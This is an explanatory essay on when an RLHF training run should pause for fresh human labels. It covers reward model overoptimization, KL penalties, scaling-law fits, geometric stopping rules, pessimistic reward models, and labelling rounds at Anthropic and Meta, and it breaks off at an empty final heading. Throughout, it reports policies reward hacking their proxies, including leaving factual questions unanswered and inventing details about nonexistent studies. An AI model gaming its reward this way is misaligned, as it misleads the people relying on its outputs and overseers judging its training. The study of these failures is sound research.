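# When a Training Run Should Pause to Ask Humans for More Feedback

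## Why a reward model fails as the policy changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. People cannot judge every output, so developers collect a limited number of judgments, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate them, and use it to score outputs during the run. Developers must decide at intervals whether to continue, stop, or collect more human judgments first. The average score climbs during the run, but it is poor evidence for any of these choices. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a problem RLHF can never fully solve, because a learned score only approximates what people want. Lambert's lecture slides describe a recurring pattern in which the training reward looks healthy while separate evaluations peak and then decline.

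### From comparisons to a training signal

Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers so that it can answer questions passably. This is the first version of the *policy*, the model being trained. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Each choice is a *label*. Developers use these labels to train the *reward model*, or *proxy*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

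A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links the numbers to the choices. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, that the person prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Reducing this penalty over all the labels pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so a raw score has no absolute meaning, and adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction.

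After this the people drop out. The policy writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. In the form that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) give in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with λ for the strength of the penalty, the policy maximizes

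r(x, y) − λ ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the current policy and π₀ the starting policy. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the starting policy to write an answer, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with λ = 0.05 the answer's score falls by 0.115. The average of this logarithm over the current policy's answers is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

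### Accuracy falls where the policy goes

In the standard pipeline, every labelled answer comes from the starting policy, and the reward model does well on new answers like these. Optimization then moves the policy away from such answers and towards whatever the reward model scores highest.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more labels on the starting policy's answers do not fix this problem. In general, no setting of a reward model's parameters matches human judgment on every answer. Training finds the setting with the lowest error on the starting policy's answers, which is usually not the one with the lowest error on the current policy's answers. The two typically coincide only at the first step of policy training. After that, even unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers would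 usually not produce the setting that is best for the current policy.

*D2PO* (2024) measured the decline, partly on tasks with a known true reward, such as fitting as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a 50-word answer. The researchers took pairs of answers from the current policy and counted how often a fixed reward model, trained on 50,000 comparisons, ranked them correctly. Its accuracy fell on most tasks as training went on, and at some points was about 50%, no better than chance. A reward model that the researchers kept updating with fresh labels stayed as accurate on the synthetic tasks. On a more realistic chat task, its advantage was smaller and came mainly early in training.

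LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found reward models more sensitive to unfamiliar responses than to unfamiliar prompts. This is a problem because policy training changes the responses but not the prompts. A good result on a fixed test set does not give much protection either. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models mismatched to the policy or to its training prompts scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. However, they lagged when PPO trained a policy against them.

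### The curve of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The problem was easy to see early on in games because the game score measures true performance. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's reward according to the model rose while its game score plummeted. Language tasks have no built-in score, and asking people for ratings often enough to plot a smooth curve of true performance is expensive.

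Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They called its score the *gold reward*. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred, and held out a tenth of the pairs for testing. On the rest they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked both scores. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. *Overoptimization* is training past that peak, where a higher proxy score no longer means better outputs.

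For reinforcement learning the gold reward fitted a short formula:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The gain over the starting policy is R = d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the setup. The slope of this curve, α − β ln d − β, reaches zero at the peak, where d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β).

If α = 2 and β = 1, values chosen only for illustration, the gain peaks at d ≈ 2.72, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. At d ≈ 7.39, or about 55 nats, the policy is no better than it was before the run. Under the formula, the gain always reaches zero at e (about 2.72) times the distance to the peak, whatever the constants. Overshooting is also worse than stopping short, since a policy that goes twice the distance to the peak keeps 61% of the best possible gain, while one that goes half the distance keeps 85%. Gao and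 colleagues observed that without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes d roughly proportional to steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would then have lost all its gain by about step 2,700.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so the peak is higher and comes at a larger d. In the illustration, cutting β from 1 to 0.8 moves the peak from d = 2.72 to d = 4.48 and raises the best gain from 2.72 to 3.59. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more labels brought higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the constants changed with the number of labels. Training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A policy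 with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL as the smaller one.

Gao and colleagues attribute the curve's downturn mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data, and give length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the labelled ones, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then produce answers so long that the extra words no longer help. Random error in the proxy is not enough to cause the downturn. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, half of any gain in proxy score is real, so true quality keeps rising as long as the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues read α as reflecting the noise and β as mostly reflecting the shift to answers outside the training data. If they are right, fresh labels on current outputs should help mainly with β.

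In these runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the popular KL penalty brought no better result at a given distance. It made the gold reward settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their setup also leaves out any gap between what a labeller picks and what that person wants, and they judged their models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy.

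### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using win rates from a GPT-4 judge in place of gold reward. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The gain disappears at twice the peak distance in the quadratic and at 2.72 times the peak distance in the logarithmic form, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

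Gold reward may level off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of 0.005, using policies and proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters and two larger reward models as gold. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, with d proportional to steps, it would have lost about 16% of its gain by step 600. Proxy reward kept rising, so the share of its gain not matched by gold reward grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Across the four pairings of policy and proxy, the final share was 41% to 66%. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but their evidence is rather thin. The drop in one exploratory run with a looser penalty was 0.067 standard deviations, which is within the range of their main runs.

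A plateau can also be harmful. Policies trained against one of the two proxies left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the other invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Neither change was visible in the average gold reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows as the square root of either ln M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The intuition is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that distance from about 3.8 to 5.2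 standard deviations. The KL allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the label count, and a larger allowance risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and noise-free labels, and its dependence on M fit the results closely (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). But every comparison came from the fixed starting policy, and the tests selected or reweighted that policy's answers without training a new one. The law therefore describes the benefit of collecting more labels up front, which diminishes quickly. They leave adaptive label collection to future work.

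Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With best-of-64 sampling, the unbacked share of the proxy gain was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for those trained on 20,000, and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

Other work suggests that true reward does not always follow the same curve when an imperfect proxy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that, like best-of-n, optimize at the time of answering. Depending on conditions, true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline at once, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimization selects. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model adjusted so that its stated probabilities matched its actual accuracy showed no sign of being exploited over 100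 steps. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. That run was short, and its questions had an answer key, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an opposite case in legal reasoning, where accuracy was measured on 84 held-out questions at three early checkpoints of a 476-step run. At steps 15, 30 and 45, the policy answered 42, 37 and 28 questions correctly, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. The KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007, a thousandth of the illustrative peak above. Part of that difference may come from how KL is calculated, since some training software averages it over the words of an answer. Even so, a KL limit that was safe in one project can't be assumed safe in the next.

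### What the developer can see, and how fast it goes stale

In a real run, a developer can see the proxy score, which rises on both sides of the gold reward peak, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point but not how far it is from the peak. Locating the peak requires α and β, which are estimated by fitting gold reward. Outside an experiment, gold reward means human judgments of the policy's current outputs, so a developer has to collect some new labels to find out whether the run needs more. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also says that overoptimization is difficult to detect without labelled examples from the regions that the policy is exploring.

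This is harder because the policy updates faster than the other parts of the process change. In Wang and colleagues' setup, each step used 512 answers, so the policy had written nearly 190,000 by the peak at step 370.

Ackermann and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to retrain the reward model after every policy update, so they retrained theirs once per 100,000 training samples. They used only the existing labels, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy was more likely to produce. On a summarization task, the win rate against reference answers rose from 63% to 74%. Most of that gain may have come from another change, which was to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 60% to 68%, and the full method reached 72%.

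The third clock is label turnaround, the time between sampling answers and getting people's verdicts on them, which is best measured in policy steps. In the legal run, verdicts that took thirty steps to come back could have arrived after a third of the correct answers had been lost. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* notes that collecting batches of labels too often wastes information in the labels already bought, while collecting them too rarely lets the policy reach regions where the reward model is unreliable.

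A *pause* is a point where people label the policy's current outputs and developers update the reward model before optimizing against it further. Many developers plan several pauses. They can halt the run until the new reward model is ready, which leaves hardware idle but keeps the labels *on-policy*, meaning that they concern outputs of the current policy rather than an earlier one. Or they can continue the run against the old reward model while people label. This keeps the hardware in use, but the labels then describe an earlier policy, and the current one has been trained further against a reward model that may be inaccurate. On the illustrative curve, if a policy is at the peak when its outputs are sent for labelling and has doubled its distance by the time the labels come back, its gain has fallen from 2.72 to 1.67.

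## Collecting labels first and stopping early

Developers can plan for stale labels by collecting every label before optimization begins, training one reward model, and keeping the policy close enough to the labelled answers that the reward model's errors stay tolerable. In this approach, called *offline* training, the policy learns from a set of human judgments that stays fixed during the run.

### The case for a single campaign

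Lambert describes a typical labelling contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and says that buyers must book high-demand subjects, such as mathematics and code, weeks in advance. A buyer who realizes that later labels would be more useful often can't move the dates. A single campaign suits this market, and many people can label at once and in any order because no label depends on what the policy learned from the one before.

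Training can be much shorter than these delays. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training DeepSeek-R1 took about 80 hours on 512 processors, which comes to about $82,000 at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. Leaving those processors idle for a week to wait for a batch of labels would have cost about $172,000, more than twice as much as the training. A developer with other work for the processors would lose less money, but would still wait a week to resume a run that takes less than four days.

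A fixed set of labels also makes results repeatable. Two runs with different penalties can use the same reward model, so any difference between them comes from the penalties or from chance. If people label each run's outputs, every run produces a different dataset, and repeating the experiment means hiring people again. Repeatability mainly benefits the developer's own staff, since as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose makers released all their human preference data and their collection methods.

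*DeepSeek-R1* adds an engineering reason. It used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, partly because they are prone to exploitation in large runs, and partly because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the pipeline. Someone who shares that concern about retraining may prefer to use a learned reward briefly, without retraining it.

The offline approach has a longer history outside language models. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real-life reinforcement learning problems are offline, because experiments in the real setting are often unsafe, illegal or costly. A hospital, for example, can't try out a half-trained treatment policy on patients. This argument applies less to a language model, because developers can show its draft answers to paid labellers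 and nobody else. The obstacle for language models is how much human judgment costs and how long it takes.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also offers some theoretical support. It measures how many bits of information a proxy carries about the true reward. Unless that number is extremely large, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a catastrophe. But for any positive number of bits, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, suggests that a fixed stock of labels could be enough for some improvement, but it doesn't establish how tight the constraint has to be.

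### Limits that developers use

The KL penalty is still the most common constraint as of 2026, according to Lambert. Developers can also set a *KL budget*, a divergence, in nats, at which the run ends. A penalty can have a large effect. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries and had a larger language model compare them with human-written ones. Its summaries won 25.6% of comparisons before reinforcement learning. PPO with a KL penalty raised this to 40.2%, at a divergence of 9.2 nats. With the same reward model but no penalty, the win rate fell to 7.2% and the divergence reached 192.6 nats.

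If Gao and colleagues' formula holds, stopping at half the distance to the peak keeps 85% of the best possible gain and uses only a quarter of the peak's KL, or about 1.8 nats instead of 7.4 on the illustrative curve. A developer who knows the peak's KL only to within a factor of four can therefore budget for the lowest value in the range and lose at most 15% of the best possible gain.

This reasoning fails if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the true goal plus an error. The problem stays weak when the errors follow a bell curve, but when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, a higher proxy score goes with lower true value among the highest-scoring outputs.

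A KL budget offers little protection here, because a policy can make a rare answer much more common without moving far from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy writes an answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1,000. A policy that writes it once in a hundred times has a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.08 nats, yet its average score is 10 points higher. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a remedy that reshapes the reward so that it has an upper bound and grows more slowly at high values. It also describes BSPO, which keeps the policy near the answers used to train the reward model. This differs from staying near the starting policy if the developer has reused labels on another model's answers.

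#### Choosing among saved policies

Developers can also let the run continue and pick the best version afterwards. They save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals. People then compare each checkpoint's answers with reference answers on prompts not used in training, and the developers keep the checkpoint that does best. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments in any case.

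Early stopping can use human labels on new outputs, but only to choose among checkpoints after training, so the reward model stays the same and the run never pauses. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Eight checkpoints take 3,200 labels, and if all eight were equally good, the apparent winner's measured win rate would still be about 3.6 points too high on average. A second set of comparisons for the winner would correct this. Checking during the run would save computing, but repeated checks of noisy results produce false alarms unless developers use a sequential test.

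A second reward model is a cheaper way to check the policy. Lambert reports a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first no longer carried over to the second. However, two reward models trained on similar answers probably share many errors, and the second will miss any exploit that both score highly.

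*EvalStop* (2026) uses scores on downstream evaluations to decide when to end a run. In a simulated mix of healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were hacking, and it flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Wasted computing fell by 22%. Of two simpler rules, stopping every run at a fixed point and stopping when the training loss levelled off, one halted far too many healthy runs and the other caught half as many hacking runs. None of this involved real training runs, so it is stronger evidence of the simple rules' weakness than of how well evaluation scores would work in practice.

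#### Using the preference reward late

DeepSeek limited the number of training steps that used preference rewards. The second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and preference rewards were used only in the last 400. Before that, the reward came from rules, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking". Its evidence is a single plot in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, declines.

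According to the paper, each step in the first stage used 512 outputs, and the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. If it kept this one, the policy generated about 205,000 outputs in those 400 steps. Wang and colleagues' gold reward peaked after nearly 190,000 outputs. The similarity may well be a coincidence, since DeepSeek-R1 has several hundred times as many parameters as their policies.

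The KL penalty probably did little to keep the policy close to its starting point. Its coefficient in the first stage was 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest one. Replacing the reference this way lets the penalty slow the policy's drift but not limit how far it eventually goes.

The price of human labels also can't explain why the developers trained only briefly against a fixed reward model. They trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They could have had new outputs judged the same way without hiring anyone.

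### A stopping rule from geometry

A limit of 400 steps or 10 nats is a guess about where true reward peaks. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping point from how fast the proxy is still rising and how wrong it could be.

They worked with small environments that have a finite number of states and actions, such as a grid in which an agent moves from square to square. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* η, a list with one entry for each combination of state s and action a:

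η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Each entry measures how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. If γ = 0.9, the first step counts 1, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81, and the entries add up to 10. For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, the list is the probability of each possible answer.

This description is useful because a policy's expected total reward is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward, J(π) = η · R. Each policy is then a point in space, each reward function is a direction, and optimizing a reward function means moving the point as far as possible in that direction. Only some points are possible, because probabilities can't be negative and the environment restricts which states can follow which. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random.

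The proxy and the true reward are two directions in this space, and θ is the angle between them. Karwowski and colleagues first project both rewards onto the space of possible policies, which removes any part of a reward that no policy can affect, and then measure θ. The two rewards rank all policies identically when θ is 0°, while moving straight along the proxy gains no true reward when θ is 90°.

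#### Why true reward turns down

Suppose θ is below 90° and the policy starts well inside the solid. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to move straight along it, and this also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't continue in that direction. It can still raise the proxy by sliding along the face, but this new direction may point away from the true reward. If it does, the proxy continues to rise while the true reward falls.

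The path may bend many times as the policy reaches one face after another. On the steepest path, the proxy gain per unit of movement never increases after a bend. A falling rate of gain is therefore a warning that the path has turned away from the proxy's direction, and a developer can measure this rate without human labels.

Corollary 1 states how low the rate may go. With πᵢ for the current policy, πᵢ₊₁ for the next one, J₁ for expected proxy reward and MR₁ for the projected proxy, training should stop at the first step where

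[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of policy movement. If it is below the threshold, the next step would lower at least one possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy, whereas above the threshold it would lower none. When the rate of gain only declines, stopping at the threshold also gives the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, so anyone implementing the rule should work from the corollary.

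Suppose the projected proxy has norm 1 and its angle to the true reward is at most θ = 30°. The policy should then stop when the proxy gain per unit falls below sin 30° = 0.5. If the next step would gain only 0.42 per unit, it is at an angle of about 65° to the proxy. It could therefore be at 95° to the true reward, which would fall by about 0.09 per unit.

Now suppose new labels lower the upper bound on θ to 20°. The threshold drops to sin 20°, or 0.34, and the same step becomes safe. The step is at most 85° from the true reward, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.08 per unit. Training can continue until the proxy gain falls below 0.34.

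#### What the rule costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they generated a true reward and ten proxies at various distances from it, then optimized each proxy more and more strongly. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented every drop.

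It also gave up a lot of true reward. The ranges below cover the two optimization methods that they tried.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% | 14–15% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% | 36–39% |
| Grid | 29–31% | 21–22% | 46–54% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% | 68–70% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% | 71–72% |

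In four out of five cases there was no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. The rule guards against a drop for every possible true reward within θ of the proxy, not just the actual one. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it where avoiding a drop is essential. The 19.3% of cases that did have a drop reflects how they generated their environments and rewards, so it can't serve as an estimate for language models.

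The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small. Good labels therefore make a drop less likely and let the policy train further before the rule stops it, because they make the proxy more accurate.

### Turning "stop" into "ask"

In Appendix F of their paper, Karwowski and colleagues sketch a version in which the developer asks for more information at the stopping point and then carries on. It works as follows:

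1. The policy optimizes the current proxy until the gain on its next step would fall below the threshold.
2. An *oracle*, which stands for people or any other expensive way to evaluate the true reward, supplies a better proxy and a smaller bound on θ.
3. If the next step now clears the threshold, training continues. If it does not, the developer asks again.

This makes the rate of proxy gain a *trigger*, a measured quantity that starts a pause when it crosses a threshold. The developer doesn't need a schedule and asks for more feedback when, based on the labels collected so far, the next training step might lower the true reward.

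Karwowski and colleagues prove in the appendix that the procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward after a finite number of questions. The solid has finitely many faces, so below some small angle, following the proxy can't move the policy the wrong way along any of them. The appendix includes no experiment. The printed loop condition again looks wrong, because it compares the policy's position with θ instead of comparing the proxy gain with the threshold.

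Later pauses are likely to require more labels. Lowering the threshold from 0.34 to 0.17 requires cutting θ from 20° to 10°. If the angle shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of labels, as many statistical errors do, halving it takes four times as many labels in total. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited and arrive immediately.

#### A bound on the angle

The rule protects the policy only if θ is no larger than the developer's bound. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the bound is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. They suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or directly from expert judgments.

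A developer could roughly estimate the angle θ from the reward model's error rate on held-out labels, after allowing for labellers' mistakes. If the true and proxy scores of a set of answers jointly follow a bell curve, the two scores rank a fraction θ/180° of random pairs differently, which is one pair in six at 30° and one in nine at 20°.

This measures the angle only for the kind of answers that people labelled, and the policy will produce other kinds during training. In the *D2PO* experiments, a fixed reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs fell at some points to about 50%. The same conversion gives an angle of 90°, at which the rule would allow no optimization. A bound estimated before the run can therefore be badly wrong by the time the rule is applied, and a better estimate requires labels on current outputs.

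#### An oracle that always helps

New labels from real people won't always reduce the angle, and may show that the earlier bound was too optimistic, so that θ has to go up. The angle may also never reach zero. If no setting of the reward model's parameters matches human judgment on every answer, as Ackermann and colleagues expect, some angle will remain however many labels the developer buys. Consistent mistakes by labellers have the same effect. With a permanent angle of 15°, the threshold can't fall below 0.26, and the developer would keep asking for labels forever at the first step that gains less than that. A usable version needs a second rule for when to give up.

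#### A small environment

The largest random environments had 512 states and up to four actions, so an occupancy measure had about 2,000 entries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Even in the small environments, Karwowski and colleagues found exact steepest ascent infeasible and used approximations. They suggest estimating occupancy from samples of the policy's behaviour, but expect this to take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

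*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) avoids listing every entry by training a classifier to estimate the ratio between occupancy measures, and it includes the classifier's error in its guarantee. A language-model developer could also track the proxy gain per unit of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is easy to compute. This would follow the same idea as the rule, but the proof would no longer apply because KL divergence measures distance differently.

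### Behaviour that early labels cannot cover

The main objection to collecting all labels first is that people can judge only behaviour that already exists. If the starting policy never cites court cases, no early label will penalize inventing one, and the reward model's score for the first invented citation will be a guess. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reports a version of this problem in experiments where all the labels came from the start of training. Lambert works on the assumption that the best preference data come from recent checkpoints of the model being trained, though he adds that the need for such data is not well documented.

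Yin and colleagues describe the problem as one of *coverage*. Offline learning can find the best policy under several standard assumptions. The weakest is that the data include every action that at least one best policy takes, in every state that policy reaches. A language model meets this condition in theory because it gives every possible answer some probability. But a few hundred thousand labelled answers will contain none of those that are very rare at the start of training, even if they become common later.

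Defenders of offline training reply that a reward model doesn't have to be right about unfamiliar answers if it is *pessimistic* about them, because training won't move the policy towards answers that score badly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which accounts for uncertainty in the reward during optimization, from improving the proxy itself, for instance by collecting more preferences.

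Xu and colleagues make an ordinary reward model pessimistic by training it on the answers it scores highest. For each prompt, they use best-of-64 sampling from the starting policy to find a high-scoring answer. Training then lowers that answer's score relative to a reference answer, while a second term in the objective keeps the reward model in agreement with the human labels. If the labels support a high score, lowering it increases the disagreement, so the score tends to stay high. If the score was only an extrapolation, the second term doesn't stop it from falling. The process repeats with new high-scoring answers and uses no new labels.

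They then ran PPO against the result without a KL penalty. The policy won 40.8% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 7.2% for the unpenalized policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was 114 nats, so a large divergence is not harmful in itself. Adding a KL penalty lowered the win rate to 36.0%, presumably because it ruled out good policies along with bad ones.

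This is decent evidence that pessimism can replace a KL limit, and weaker evidence that it improves on one. The ordinary reward model with a KL penalty already reached 40.2%. The gap was wider on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. There the pessimistic method scored 98.3%, and the ordinary one with a penalty scored 91.8%. Both tests used small models, and language models judged the outputs instead of people.

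The theoretical guarantee also depends on coverage. It bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of any other policy that the labels cover, assuming that some setting of the reward model matches the true reward exactly. The bound grows roughly with the square of a coefficient that measures how poorly the labels cover the other policy, and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If the coefficient doubles, keeping the same bound requires about sixteen times as many labels.

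Pessimism can thus keep a policy away from answers that nobody has judged, but it can't show which of them are good. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that collecting labels during training costs more but can overcome it, because the developer can then seek data on better policies. Yin and colleagues describe a middle course they call low-adaptive exploration, in which the policy that gathers the data changes only a few times.

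## Pausing for a few planned rounds

A developer can collect labels in a few *rounds*, on dates set in advance, as a middle option between a single labelling campaign and constant labelling. In each round, people label answers from the latest policy. The developer then trains a reward model on those labels and trains a policy against that reward model.

Planned rounds fit the way developers buy labels. Under a contract with weekly deliveries, a developer can have each delivery cover a newer policy without paying for more labels than if they all covered the starting policy. Knowing the dates in advance also helps the developer book labellers with scarce skills. During each pause, developers can test the new reward model on labels held back from its training, and reject it if agreement is too low before any policy trains against it.

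Most of the benefit may come from the first few rounds, because the first batch of labels on a trained policy's answers covers many unfamiliar kinds of answers at once.

Pauses planned in advance don't depend on what the policy is doing. If the policy starts exploiting the reward model the day after a pause, it keeps training against that faulty model until the next pause. How much harm this does depends largely on whether developers keep the damaged policy or go back to an earlier one.

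### Weekly labels at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early use of rounds at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers collected labels on helpfulness in three stages, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters. The first 44,000 comparisons used answers from a model trained without reinforcement learning. The next 52,000 used answers from best-of-n sampling with an early reward model, usually with n = 16. The last 22,000, or about 4,400 a week, used answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

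The researchers collected labels in rounds because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where labelled answers were scarce. A policy trained to score highly produces such answers, so labelling them fills the gap. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so the researchers showed labellers answers from several snapshots at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds. They mixed each new batch of labels with the old ones, then trained new reward models and new policies instead of continuing to train the previous round's policy.

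Labellers clearly preferred the resulting policies to ones trained only on the first two stages. But the newer policies had about 20% more labels and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They used the same settings to train one policy with the 44,000 first-stage comparisons and another with about 15,000 from each stage. Labellers again clearly preferred the policy with the mixed labels, so the number of labels can't explain the whole benefit. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, though, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 stage and the two policies trained on different prompts.

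Meta worked on a larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it collected 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of its chat model. Before each new round, the developers gathered labels on the latest versions' answers because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the chat model starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

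They also held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test their reward models. A test of that size measures an accuracy of 65% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy, but a one-point gain could easily be noise.

Labelling took longer than the reinforcement learning it was meant to correct. PPO training of the 70-billion-parameter model ran for 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours.

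A policy can evidently lose skills in a round whose data don't exercise them. For the first few versions, Meta's developers used a simpler method than PPO, selecting answers by best-of-n sampling and training the next version to imitate them. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. The developers then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem, though they give no figures.

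### What later reports disclose

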